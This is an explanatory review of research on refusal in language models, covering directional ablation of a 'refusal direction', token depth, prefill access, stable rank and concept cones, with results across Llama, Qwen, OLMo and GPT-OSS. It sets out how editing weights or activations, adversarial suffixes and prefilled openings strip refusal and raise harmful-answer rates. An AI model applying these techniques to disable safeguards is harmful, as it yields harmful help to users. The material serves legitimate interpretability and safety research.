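# Measuring how concentrated or distributed refusal is across language model families

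## What it means for refusal to be strong, concentrated or distributed

A refusal is an answer in which a large language model declines to do what the request asks, usually because the request is harmful. Developers train chat models to refuse, and researchers have three common ways of measuring how well this training worked. They delete one direction from the model's internal activity and count the refusals that remain, check how far into an answer the model can still refuse, or give the model a standard list of harmful requests and score its answers. Each method measures a different property, and a model can have one without the others, although people read all three as measures of how "strong" refusal is.

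### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. A refusal therefore starts as a high probability on a few possible first tokens, and each later token depends on the tokens before it.

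Inside the model, each token has an activation: a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, that a stack of layers updates one after another. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and each layer does two things to it:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

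In each layer, parallel attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An early layer's output therefore stays available to later layers unless a later component cancels it. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in the residual stream, so that an activation further along a direction carries more of the concept. A refusal direction is one such direction, usually computed as the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones.

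A chat model's template wraps the user's request in marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi and colleagues take their refusal direction from the markers after the request, when the model has read the whole request but has not started its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant's markers again partway through an answer and found that activations at those markers separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than activations at the answer's own tokens. A comparison of two models has to use each model's own template, or it may measure the effects of formatting.

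Training produces a large set of numbers called weights. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it and look inside. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo are open in this sense. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API).

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, and some evidence suggests that families are a sensible unit of comparison. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal varies less within families than across them. On ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) rose only from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. The paper does not claim that later generations will stay this similar, which depends on developers keeping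 their post-training objectives stable.

### How post-training teaches refusal

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, is not reliably safe. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A judge model found harmful help in 39.0% of the base model's answers, and in 3.0% after its first round of chat training. All training after the text-prediction stage is called post-training, and it relies mostly on a handful of methods.

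Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is imitation. The developer collects requests with model answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. For refusal, the collection mixes harmful requests that end in a refusal with benign ones that end in help. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

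where $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the target answer, $x_h$ a harmful request with its refusal $y_r$, and $x_b$ a benign request with its ordinary answer $y_a$. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance: a higher value puts more emphasis on safety and may cost usefulness.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds these pairs from the model's own answers. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and if the samples include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred one. The pairs therefore come from prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers unsafely. Odds ratio preference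 optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation and preference training in a single stage and needs no frozen copy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) seem to teach different things. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, SFT taught the model how to phrase a refusal and DPO taught it when to refuse. Adding DPO reduced refusals of benign prompts to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. However, DPO did not reward the model for writing fluent Hausa.

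Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes during training. Under RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and its prediction serves as the reward $r$. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) uses an automatic check in its place, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Either way the standard objective is

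$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x))]$$

The second term, a KL divergence, penalises the model $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

How these methods affect refusal depends mainly on the data used with them. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides the clearest example because it publishes the training recipe. For the 7B reasoning model, Think, safety prompts make up about 4% of the SFT data (89,642 of 2,268,468) and about 6% of the DPO data (11,881 of 200,000). The reinforcement-learning set of 104,869 prompts covers maths, coding, instruction following and general chat, and has no safety category. The developers also dropped the KL penalty, so refusal could change in this last stage without anyone intending it. During this stage, the developers'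 own safety score rose from 67.7 to 70.7 for Think and fell from 89.9 to 87.6 for the 7B Instruct model.

In the DPO stage, the preferred answer to each Think prompt comes from a strong Qwen model and the rejected one from a much weaker Qwen model, so the contrast is between better and worse reasoning. The two answers don't necessarily differ in whether they refuse. Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and Think branches. On a different set of tests, the developers' score for the 7B Think model rose slightly at the same step, from 65.8 to 67.7.

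DPO on general preferences can also weaken refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) finished pretraining two copies of one checkpoint, one on 500 million tokens of web text and the other on 500 million tokens of safety text, then put both through the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The copy trained on safety text lost less refusal during DPO, although its refusal after SFT was not uniformly higher. A refusal test between SFT and DPO could therefore have missed the difference.

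### Four properties that "strong refusal" runs together

The simplest property of refusal is its rate, the share of a set of requests that a model declines. A model that refuses indiscriminately also has a high refusal rate on harmful requests, so that rate should be reported with an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, after being trained to refuse by SFT, refused 59.6% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, compared with 6.0% for the base model.

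Refusal is more concentrated the fewer internal parts of a model it depends on. Arditi and colleagues found that deleting a single direction stopped most refusals in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a different result for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Deleting the direction estimated at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals on fresh requests into coherent answers. Deleting another candidate direction removed 88% of refusals, but only by damaging the model so that its output became incoherent, which is not evidence of where refusal is located.

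In this literature, "distributed" can also mean spread across many model components. Nguyen and colleagues mostly count components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks, and they cite earlier work that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to about 50 attention heads. But many heads can write to the same direction. Refusal would then be distributed over components but concentrated in one direction, so switching off any one head would have little effect, while deleting the direction would have a large effect. The term is therefore ambiguous unless a paper states which unit it counts.

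Refusal also has a token depth, meaning how far into an answer post-training still changes what the model says to a harmful request. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. In a token-by-token comparison, the chat model differed most from its base version in the first few tokens.

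They attribute this to the training methods. In SFT the model imitates human examples, and people do not naturally write an answer that begins to help and then refuses. In RLHF the reward is given to the model's own answers. Once the model opens with a refusal nearly every time, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training can't penalise what would follow one. But the depth can vary with the method of preference training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models.

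Refusal can also be even or uneven across kinds of request. An overall rate of 90% might mean 90% in each of ten categories, or 100% in nine and 0% in the tenth. The wording of a request matters as well as its topic. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B after ORPO gave harmful answers to 1.2% of 420 prompts built from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, and to 21.8% of 2,000 adversarially worded prompts from WildJailbreak. The same model judged the answers to both sets. After SFT on examples with written-out reasoning, the two figures were 6.7% and 45.3%. In both cases, the StrongREJECT figure alone would greatly understate how often the model gave harmful answers to the adversarially worded prompts.

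A model that refuses more harmful requests than another can still refuse far fewer once a single direction is removed from its activations. For example, two hypothetical models receive the same 100 harmful requests, and model A refuses 99 while model B refuses 80. An experimenter then estimates the refusal direction in each model, subtracts from every activation its component along that direction, and repeats the requests. Model A now refuses 4 and model B refuses 70. A's refusal rate was 19 points higher than B's before the intervention, but its residual refusal, the share of requests still refused afterward, is 66 points lower.

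A might have learned one general signal for "harmful" on which all its refusals depend. B might have several, perhaps one for weapons and another for fraud, so that losing one has little effect on its refusals. The experimenter could also have estimated the wrong direction for B. The figures don't determine the other two properties either. B's 20 failures could be scattered across topics or all be requests for help with fraud, and either model's refusal might depend only on the first few tokens of its response.

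Which model is safer depends on whether users can access the weights. If the developer keeps the weights private, users can only type requests, and A is safer. If the weights are public, A's 99% refusal rate holds only for users who don't modify the model. B keeps most of its refusals under that one intervention, but it answers a fifth of harmful requests even without it.

### What access each measurement needs

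| Measurement | What the experimenter needs | Open weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | To read and change activations inside the model | Yes | Developer only |
| Token depth, by comparing probabilities | Token probabilities from the chat model and its base version | Yes, if the base version is public | In practice, developer only |
| Token depth, by preset opening | To fix the first tokens of the answer | Yes | Only if the API allows it |
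| Benchmark scores | To send requests and read answers | Yes | Yes |

The third row now applies to fewer closed models. In a preset opening, or prefill, the experimenter fixes the first tokens of an answer and the model continues from there. In 2024, Qi and colleagues cited Claude as a closed model whose interface offered this. Documentation from Anthropic, Claude's developer, still described the feature in October 2025, though not for the mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. By April 2026 the newest Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, no longer supported it, according to Classmethod's developer blog post *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026). Removing the feature closes one route around refusal, but it also prevents outsiders from using prefills to test whether refusal in those models extends past the opening.

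Even within the benchmark row, refusal rates can measure different things. Many recent models write out a reasoning trace before the final answer, and the trace can contain harmful help even when the answer is a refusal. Latif and colleagues therefore score the answer both alone and together with the trace. The second score requires a visible trace, which is usually unavailable for closed models. A closed model may also have separate filters that block requests or answers. Its refusal rate then describes the whole service, while an open model's rate describes the weights.

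Outsiders can thus compare how often and how evenly open and closed models refuse, provided they score only final answers. They can compare token depth in a closed model as long as its API lets them preset the opening of the response. They cannot measure concentration in a closed model, so they cannot tell whether one that refuses 99% of harmful requests is built like A or like B. To study training, researchers need still more access, including the checkpoints between stages. OLMo 3's developers released theirs, so Latif and colleagues could test twelve 7B versions of one model, from the base through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

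## What removing a single refusal direction shows

Later papers on directional ablation, which deletes one direction from a model's activations, mostly adapt the procedure of Arditi and colleagues. The summary "refusal is one direction" claims more than their experiment can show. If ablation fails to remove refusal, that doesn't establish that refusal is distributed, because the failure could have other causes.

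### How the measurement works

Arditi and colleagues start from 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The model reads each instruction, and the experimenter records its activations in every layer at the template markers that follow. For layer $l$ and marker $i$, the difference in means is

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

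where $\mu$ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the mean over the harmless ones. Every pair of layer and marker gives its own vector, so a model with 32 layers and five markers gives 160 candidates.

They choose among the candidates on separate validation data, with 32 instructions of each kind. Generating full answers for every candidate would take too long, so they score only the first token. If $P$ is the total probability of the few tokens with which the model usually opens a refusal, the score is the log-odds

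$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is above zero when a refusal is more likely than not. They pick the candidate whose removal lowers this score most on harmful instructions, provided that it passes three checks. Adding it to harmless instructions must push the score above zero, and removing it must leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. It also must not come from the last layers, where a direction may simply stand for the word that opens a refusal. Deleting such a direction would stop the model from writing the word without affecting whatever led it to refuse.

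For the removal itself, the experimenter divides the chosen vector by its length to get the unit vector $\hat r$, and replaces every activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r\cdot x)$$

The dot product $\hat r\cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $\hat r$, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, the mean activation is $(5, 5)$ on harmful requests and $(2, 1)$ on harmless ones. The difference, $(3, 4)$, has length 5, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. For $x = (5, 5)$, the dot product with $\hat r$ is $3 + 4 = 7$, and subtracting $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. For the harmless mean, the dot product is 2, and subtracting $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$ leaves the same point.

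Removal therefore makes the average activations for harmful and harmless requests identical at the layer that supplied the direction. Individual requests can still differ along the thousands of other directions in a real model. Removal also changes harmless activations, because it sets their component along $\hat r$ to zero instead of its usual value, which is 2 in the example. The experimenter has to check that the model still handles ordinary tasks after this change.

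Arditi and colleagues remove the direction at every layer and every token, so that no later layer can write it back. In the reverse test, they add the full vector $r$ to the activations of a harmless request, only at the layer where $r$ was computed. In the toy model, this moves the harmless mean to $(2, 1) + (3, 4) = (5, 5)$, which is the harmful mean. If the direction matters for refusal, the model should refuse harmless requests after this change.

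### What the experiments found

Arditi and colleagues study 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They class the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning and the rest as aligned by preference optimisation. The test set is JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests in ten categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. None of these requests appears in the data used to find the directions.

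Each answer gets two scores. The keyword score counts it as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the safety score uses a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to detect harmful content. An answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the modified Llama-3 70B explained that it is round. Both scores are also sometimes wrong.

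Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. Removing the direction cut refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could strain the body. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so the test detects large effects well but can't rank models that differ by a few points.

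The differences between families are clearest on another benchmark, HarmBench, from which Arditi and colleagues used 159 requests. They used a classifier to measure the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. For this test they removed the direction by editing the model's weights, which is mathematically equivalent to removing it from the activations. They ran each modified model with and without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

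| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The wording of the system prompts does not seem to be the main reason attack success is lower for the modified Llama-2 models than for the modified Qwen models. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is one neutral sentence. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to the modified Qwen models, attack success fell only to 75.5% for the 7B model and 78.0% for the 14B. Across 12 different system prompts, attack success averaged 30.0% for the modified Llama-2 7B (standard deviation 23.3 points) and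 76.7% for the modified Qwen 7B (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama-2 seems to follow system-level instructions more closely than Qwen does, at least on safety.

How much refusal remains after removing the direction therefore depends on the system prompt as well as the model. In Llama-2 70B, the removal appears to have almost no effect when the model is tested with its system prompt, but appears to cause a serious loss of refusal when it is tested without one.

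The Llama-2 figures also limit the single-direction claim. With the direction removed, the 70B model writes harmful answers for 62.9% of requests when it has no system prompt, but for only 4.4% when it has one, so the prompt must act through something outside that direction. The chat templates that Arditi and colleagues list contain no system prompt, so their direction may miss whatever the model uses when one is present.

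### What a successful removal establishes

The argument from these results to a claim about how the model works has five premises:

1. Harmful and harmless requests differ, on average, along $\hat r$.
2. With $\hat r$ removed, the model answers harmful requests that it used to refuse.
3. Its answers stay coherent and it does other tasks about as well as before, so the removal didn't simply break it.
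4. Removing some other direction doesn't have the same effect.
5. Adding $r$ makes the model refuse harmless requests.

If all five premises hold, then for the models and prompts tested, refusal depends on something the model represents along $\hat r$, and adding more of it is enough to trigger a refusal. The average difference between the two sets of requests exists by construction and isn't evidence for this on its own, since the requests also differ in vocabulary and subject. The causal evidence comes from the two interventions, and the premises about coherence, ability and other directions rule out more mundane explanations for their effects.

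Another experiment suggests that the direction also matters when the model's activations are not edited. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful instructions with and without an adversarial suffix, a string appended to a request to prevent refusal. With the suffix, the refusals disappeared and activations along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, as expected if the direction controls refusal. Random suffixes of the same length left the activations high. The attention heads that write most strongly to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the adversarial suffix. The experiment covered only one small model and one adversarial suffix.

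Refusal can depend on more than one direction even if removing a single direction stops it. Suppose a model has two internal signals, $a$, which tracks harm, and $b$, which tracks whether the user is asking the model to do something, and it refuses only when both exceed 5. Harmful requests average $(7, 6)$ and harmless ones $(1, 6)$, so the difference in means is $(6, 0)$ and the experimenter finds only $a$. Removing $a$ stops every refusal, and adding the difference to a harmless request gives $(7, 6)$ and causes one. Both tests succeed, but the method can't detect that refusal also depends on $b$, because $b$ has the same average in both sets of requests.

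Removing the direction doesn't show that it means "refuse". Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a functional label and say that the direction might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Refusal and harm are hard to test separately because the same requests usually define both. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared the refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B with a separate direction for harm. At the end of the user's instruction, their cosine similarity was 0.977, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The contrasts used to find the two directions overlap at that position, so the paper treats the match as close to a tautology. Inside the model's reasoning, where the two are less entangled, the similarity was 0.49.

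Whether the direction represents harm or the decision to decline matters for anyone who wants to strengthen refusal. If it represents harm, a model without it may no longer detect that a request is dangerous. If it represents the decision, the model may detect the danger and answer anyway, and the refusal count is the same in either case.

### What a failed removal establishes

The clearest failure so far comes from the same work, a single-author preprint of September 2026. Besides the end-of-prompt direction, which succeeded on 4% of fresh requests, the author tested two directions from the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B writes before it answers. The direction from the last reasoning token turned no refusals into coherent answers. The other, averaged over the whole reasoning trace, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The appendix doesn't say how many requests these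 percentages are based on, so their margin of error can't be calculated.

The preprint concludes that refusal in GPT-OSS is distributed. Another toy model shows how this would explain the result. Suppose a model has one signal for weapons and one for fraud, and refuses when either exceeds 3. Weapons requests are at $(9, 1)$, fraud requests at $(1, 9)$ and harmless ones at $(1, 1)$. With equal numbers of each harmful kind, the harmful mean is $(5, 5)$ and the difference in means is $(4, 4)$. Removing that direction moves a weapons request to $(4, -4)$ and a fraud request to $(-4, 4)$. Each still has a signal above 3, so the model refuses both, even though the direction was estimated exactly and removed completely.

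The preprint's other evidence that refusal is distributed comes from OLMo 3 7B, where the author traced which attention heads write to the refusal direction. The strongest head accounted for 11.7% of the total effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. Yet removing one direction from OLMo 3 cut its refusal rate on held-out harmful requests from 57.5% to zero, so a large number of contributing heads can't explain why the edit failed in GPT-OSS.

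More specifically, GPT-OSS may make or remake the decision while it reasons. When the author inserted reasoning that called a benign request harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. A direction from the end of the prompt might then capture only an initial assessment. This is plausible, but if the decision had simply moved to the end of the reasoning, the direction taken from there should have done better, and it did worse.

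The experimenter may also have estimated the direction badly. Sampling noise is the simplest cause and the easiest to check, by estimating the direction separately from each half of the requests and comparing the results. On OLMo 3, with 400 requests of each kind, this check gave a reliability of 0.99. A reliable estimate can still be wrong if the relevant activity is at another layer or token. Arditi and colleagues search every layer and every marker after the request, while the GPT-OSS appendix reports three directions.

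Outliers are another possible cause. In the preprint's sample from GPT-OSS, one activation dimension held about 70% of the variance, and an outlier that large can distort a mean. But outliers alone are a weak explanation, because the same method reduced refusal from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, which has a dimension with 59% of the variance.

The method of removing a direction also affects the result. OLMo 3's zero refusals came from an edit to the weights. Subtracting a refusal direction from the activations at one layer instead raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text. The preprint treats these as two interventions on the same direction but lists different layers for them, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Still, someone who ran only the second test might have reported that OLMo 3 resists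 ablation.

Removal can also fail because of the harmless requests used for comparison, rather than because of the model. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) computed refusal directions for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Removing the directions barely changed refusal when the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones, but eliminated it when they were general. The study used only ten test requests and removed several directions at once, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

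Petrov's explanation is that matching the topics cancels most of the difference and leaves a vector too short to have an effect. Length can't matter under the formula above, because the experimenter rescales every direction to length 1. But sampling error changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. An error of length 1, at right angles to the true difference, turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees and a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees. If removing a direction works only when the harmless requests are about other subjects, part of what it deletes may also be the subject matter.

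Adding the direction to harmless requests helps to separate these explanations. In the weapons-and-fraud model, adding $(4, 4)$ to a harmless request gives $(5, 5)$ and triggers a refusal, even though removing the direction doesn't stop any refusals. A direction unrelated to refusal should fail both tests, so failing both suggests a bad estimate, while failing only the removal test suggests that the model has several routes to refusal.

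For GPT-OSS, a gross error in the method is unlikely. The harmful requests used to find the end-of-prompt direction covered many categories, and the same general approach removed every refusal in OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5-7B, though only about half in Llama-3.1-8B. The result supports the narrow claim that none of these three directions, when removed alone, stops the model from refusing while leaving it coherent. Distributed refusal is the most natural explanation, but stronger evidence would be a set of directions that stops refusal when removed together but not when any one is removed alone. Work on concept cones and stable rank tries to measure this.

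### Controls for coherence, ability and random directions

If removing a direction breaks the model, its output contains no stock refusal phrases, so a keyword score counts the damage as a successful removal of refusal. GPT-OSS's 88% would have looked like strong evidence for a single direction on that score alone. Arditi and colleagues' second score gives some protection, because a safety classifier should find nothing harmful in gibberish. A drop in refusals with no rise in harmful answers is therefore a warning sign. Checking directly whether the text makes sense is better, because a model that has become vague or evasive but is still coherent can produce the same pattern.

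A model that still writes coherent text may have lost other abilities. Arditi and colleagues ran every modified model on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and found an average drop of less than 1%. The largest exception was Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so the deleted direction may also help models correct a false premise.

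General tests can miss a narrower loss. In the preprint on GPT-OSS, removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on 48 moral-judgement questions from 75% to 60.4%. Random directions of the same size left it at about 74.7%. Removal at half strength lowered accuracy by 8.3 points while the refusal rate was still 90%. The full drop amounts to seven questions, with a 95% interval of 6 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain. But accuracy fell while the model was still refusing most requests, which suggests that in this model the direction carries information about right and wrong that the model uses for more than refusing.

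Removing random directions tests whether the choice of direction matters. If removing a random direction stops as many refusals as removing the refusal direction, the experiment shows that the model's refusals are fragile, but not where they are represented. On OLMo 3, removing each of five random directions at one layer changed none of 100 decisions, as expected.

Directions with a known meaning are a stricter and more informative control than random directions, which barely overlap with anything the model uses because the space has thousands of dimensions. On the same 100 requests, removing a direction for moral judgement turned 12 answers into refusals, and removing a direction for the assistant's tone of voice changed only one decision.

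In one study, removing random directions eliminated nearly as many refusals as removing the refusal direction. For *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked models survey questions about values, including sensitive topics such as gender equality and religious tolerance. They removed a refusal direction from Tulu-3-8B, an open chat model, at each of its 32 layers separately, with 20 items per layer. This eliminated between 80% and 100% of refusals, depending on the layer. At the one layer that reached 100%, five random directions eliminated 88% on average (±3 points). In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the refusal direction eliminated 95% to 100% of refusals, but was not significantly better than removing random directions at any layer.

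Zahraei and colleagues report the Tulu-3 difference as highly significant (p = 0.0006). A t-test on the five random directions gives roughly that value if it treats the 100% as exact. But the 100% is 20 out of 20 items, and the gap between it and the random directions' average of 88% is between two and three items. The 95% interval for 20 out of 20 extends down to about 83%, which is below that average.

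The choice of layer further weakens the comparison. Zahraei and colleagues tested the refusal direction at 32 layers, then compared the best result with random directions at that layer alone, so the refusal direction had 32 chances to score 100% and the random directions had far fewer. If the true rate at every layer were 88%, each layer would have about an 8% chance of a perfect score, and a sweep of 32 layers would produce two or three perfect scores by luck, more than the one they found.

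Deleting random directions also had a surprisingly large effect. In a model of this size, a random direction holds on average about one four-thousandth of an activation's squared length, so deleting it should change very little. The most likely explanation is that these refusals were weak to begin with. A model that declines to give its opinion on a survey question may be close to answering, so a small disturbance could make it answer, while a refusal to help with a weapon may be much more stable. In OLMo 3, deleting random directions changed nothing on harmful requests, which fits this explanation, although the two studies also differ in model and method.

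The sweep is therefore weak evidence both that the refusal direction is special in Tulu-3 and that random directions would stop refusals of harmful requests. A better test would use harmful requests, include many more than 20 of them, and compare the random directions across all 32 layers.

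## One direction, several directions or a subspace

The claim that refusal has five dimensions can mean that activations for refused and answered requests differ along five directions, that changing any one of five directions changes whether the model refuses, or that an experimenter has to remove all five directions before the model stops refusing. Papers use "dimension" in all three senses, and the three numbers can differ for the same model.

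Suppose every harmful request produces two signals, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$, along perpendicular directions, and harmless requests produce neither. Harmful and harmless requests then differ along two directions, however the model uses the signals. If the model refuses when $a + b > 1$, removing either signal stops refusal, because the sum falls from 1.6 to 0.6 without $a$ and to exactly 1 without $b$. If the model instead refuses when either signal exceeds 0.5, refusal stops only when both are removed.

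| Intervention | Model refuses when $a + b > 1$ | Model refuses when $a$ or $b$ exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove $a$ from a harmful request | Answers | Refuses |
| Remove $b$ from a harmful request | Answers | Refuses |
| Remove both | Answers | Answers |
| Add $a = 1$ to a harmless request | Answers | Refuses |
| Add $b = 0.6$ to a harmless request | Answers | Refuses |

Removal and addition thus give opposite results in both models. An experimenter who ran only one of the two tests would miscount.

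The removal count also depends on which directions the experimenter tries. The difference in means here is $(1, 0.6)$, and removing that direction takes every harmful request to $(0, 0)$, which stops refusal under both rules. One direction is enough because every harmful request contains the two signals in the same proportion, whereas one was not enough in the earlier weapons-and-fraud model. An experimenter who tests only a narrow set of requests can therefore mistake two signals for one.

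### Stable rank

Stable rank condenses a representation into one number. The experimenter stacks vectors into a matrix, for example one row for each harmful request, holding the difference between its activation and that of a harmless request. A singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value $\sigma_i$, which measures how much of the rows lies along it. The stable rank is

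$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_{\max}^2}$$

A matrix with singular values $(10, 2, 1)$ has a stable rank of $105/100 = 1.05$, and one with singular values $(5, 5, 5)$ has a stable rank of $75/25 = 3$. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 3, but nearly all of the first one's squared Frobenius norm lies along a single direction.

Stable rank is 1 divided by the leading direction's share of the total squared length, so it is sensitive to outliers. In the GPT-OSS sample where one activation dimension held about 70% of the variance, the stable rank of the centred activations can't exceed $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, however the model represents refusal.

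Stable rank also depends on which matrix it is computed from. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) computes it separately for the training targets, the gradients and the activation changes that the gradients cause. It reports that fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings can raise stable rank and weaken the effect of removing one direction. But stable rank only describes how a matrix's content is spread across directions, so the model's decision could still depend on a direction with a singular value of 1.

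### Concept cones

The best-known evidence for more than one refusal direction concerns the control count. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used optimisation, rather than the difference in means, to search for directions with two properties: adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

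Removing the optimised direction had fewer side effects than removing the difference in means. Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the optimised direction removed, and to 52.8 with the difference in means removed. Across seven models, the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. Removing the difference in means therefore deletes more than is necessary to stop refusal.

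They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone with perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ is the set

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter-plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$. The weights can't be negative, because adding the reverse of a refusal direction would weaken refusal. Every direction in the cone should control refusal by itself, so Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time.

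*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The weakest directions became much less effective as the cones grew, so five isn't a sharp limit, and the reported dimension depends on how weak a direction can be and still count. The decline was faster in the smaller Qwen 2.5 models, possibly because their activations have fewer dimensions (1,536 in the 1.5B model, compared with 5,120 in the 14B model) and so can hold fewer effective perpendicular directions. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions.

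If removing any one direction in a five-dimensional cone stops refusal, the removal count is one, so the five dimensions don't make refusal five times as hard to remove. A model with only one refusal mechanism can also have a cone. The toy model that refuses when $a + b > 1$ decides using a single number, but it has a two-dimensional cone because removing any direction between $a$ and $b$ stops refusal and adding enough of any of them causes it.

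### Why perpendicular directions need not be independent

Perpendicular directions look independent because removing one leaves the other's component untouched. If $r^\top v = 0$ and both have length 1, then

$$r^\top(x - v v^\top x) = r^\top x$$

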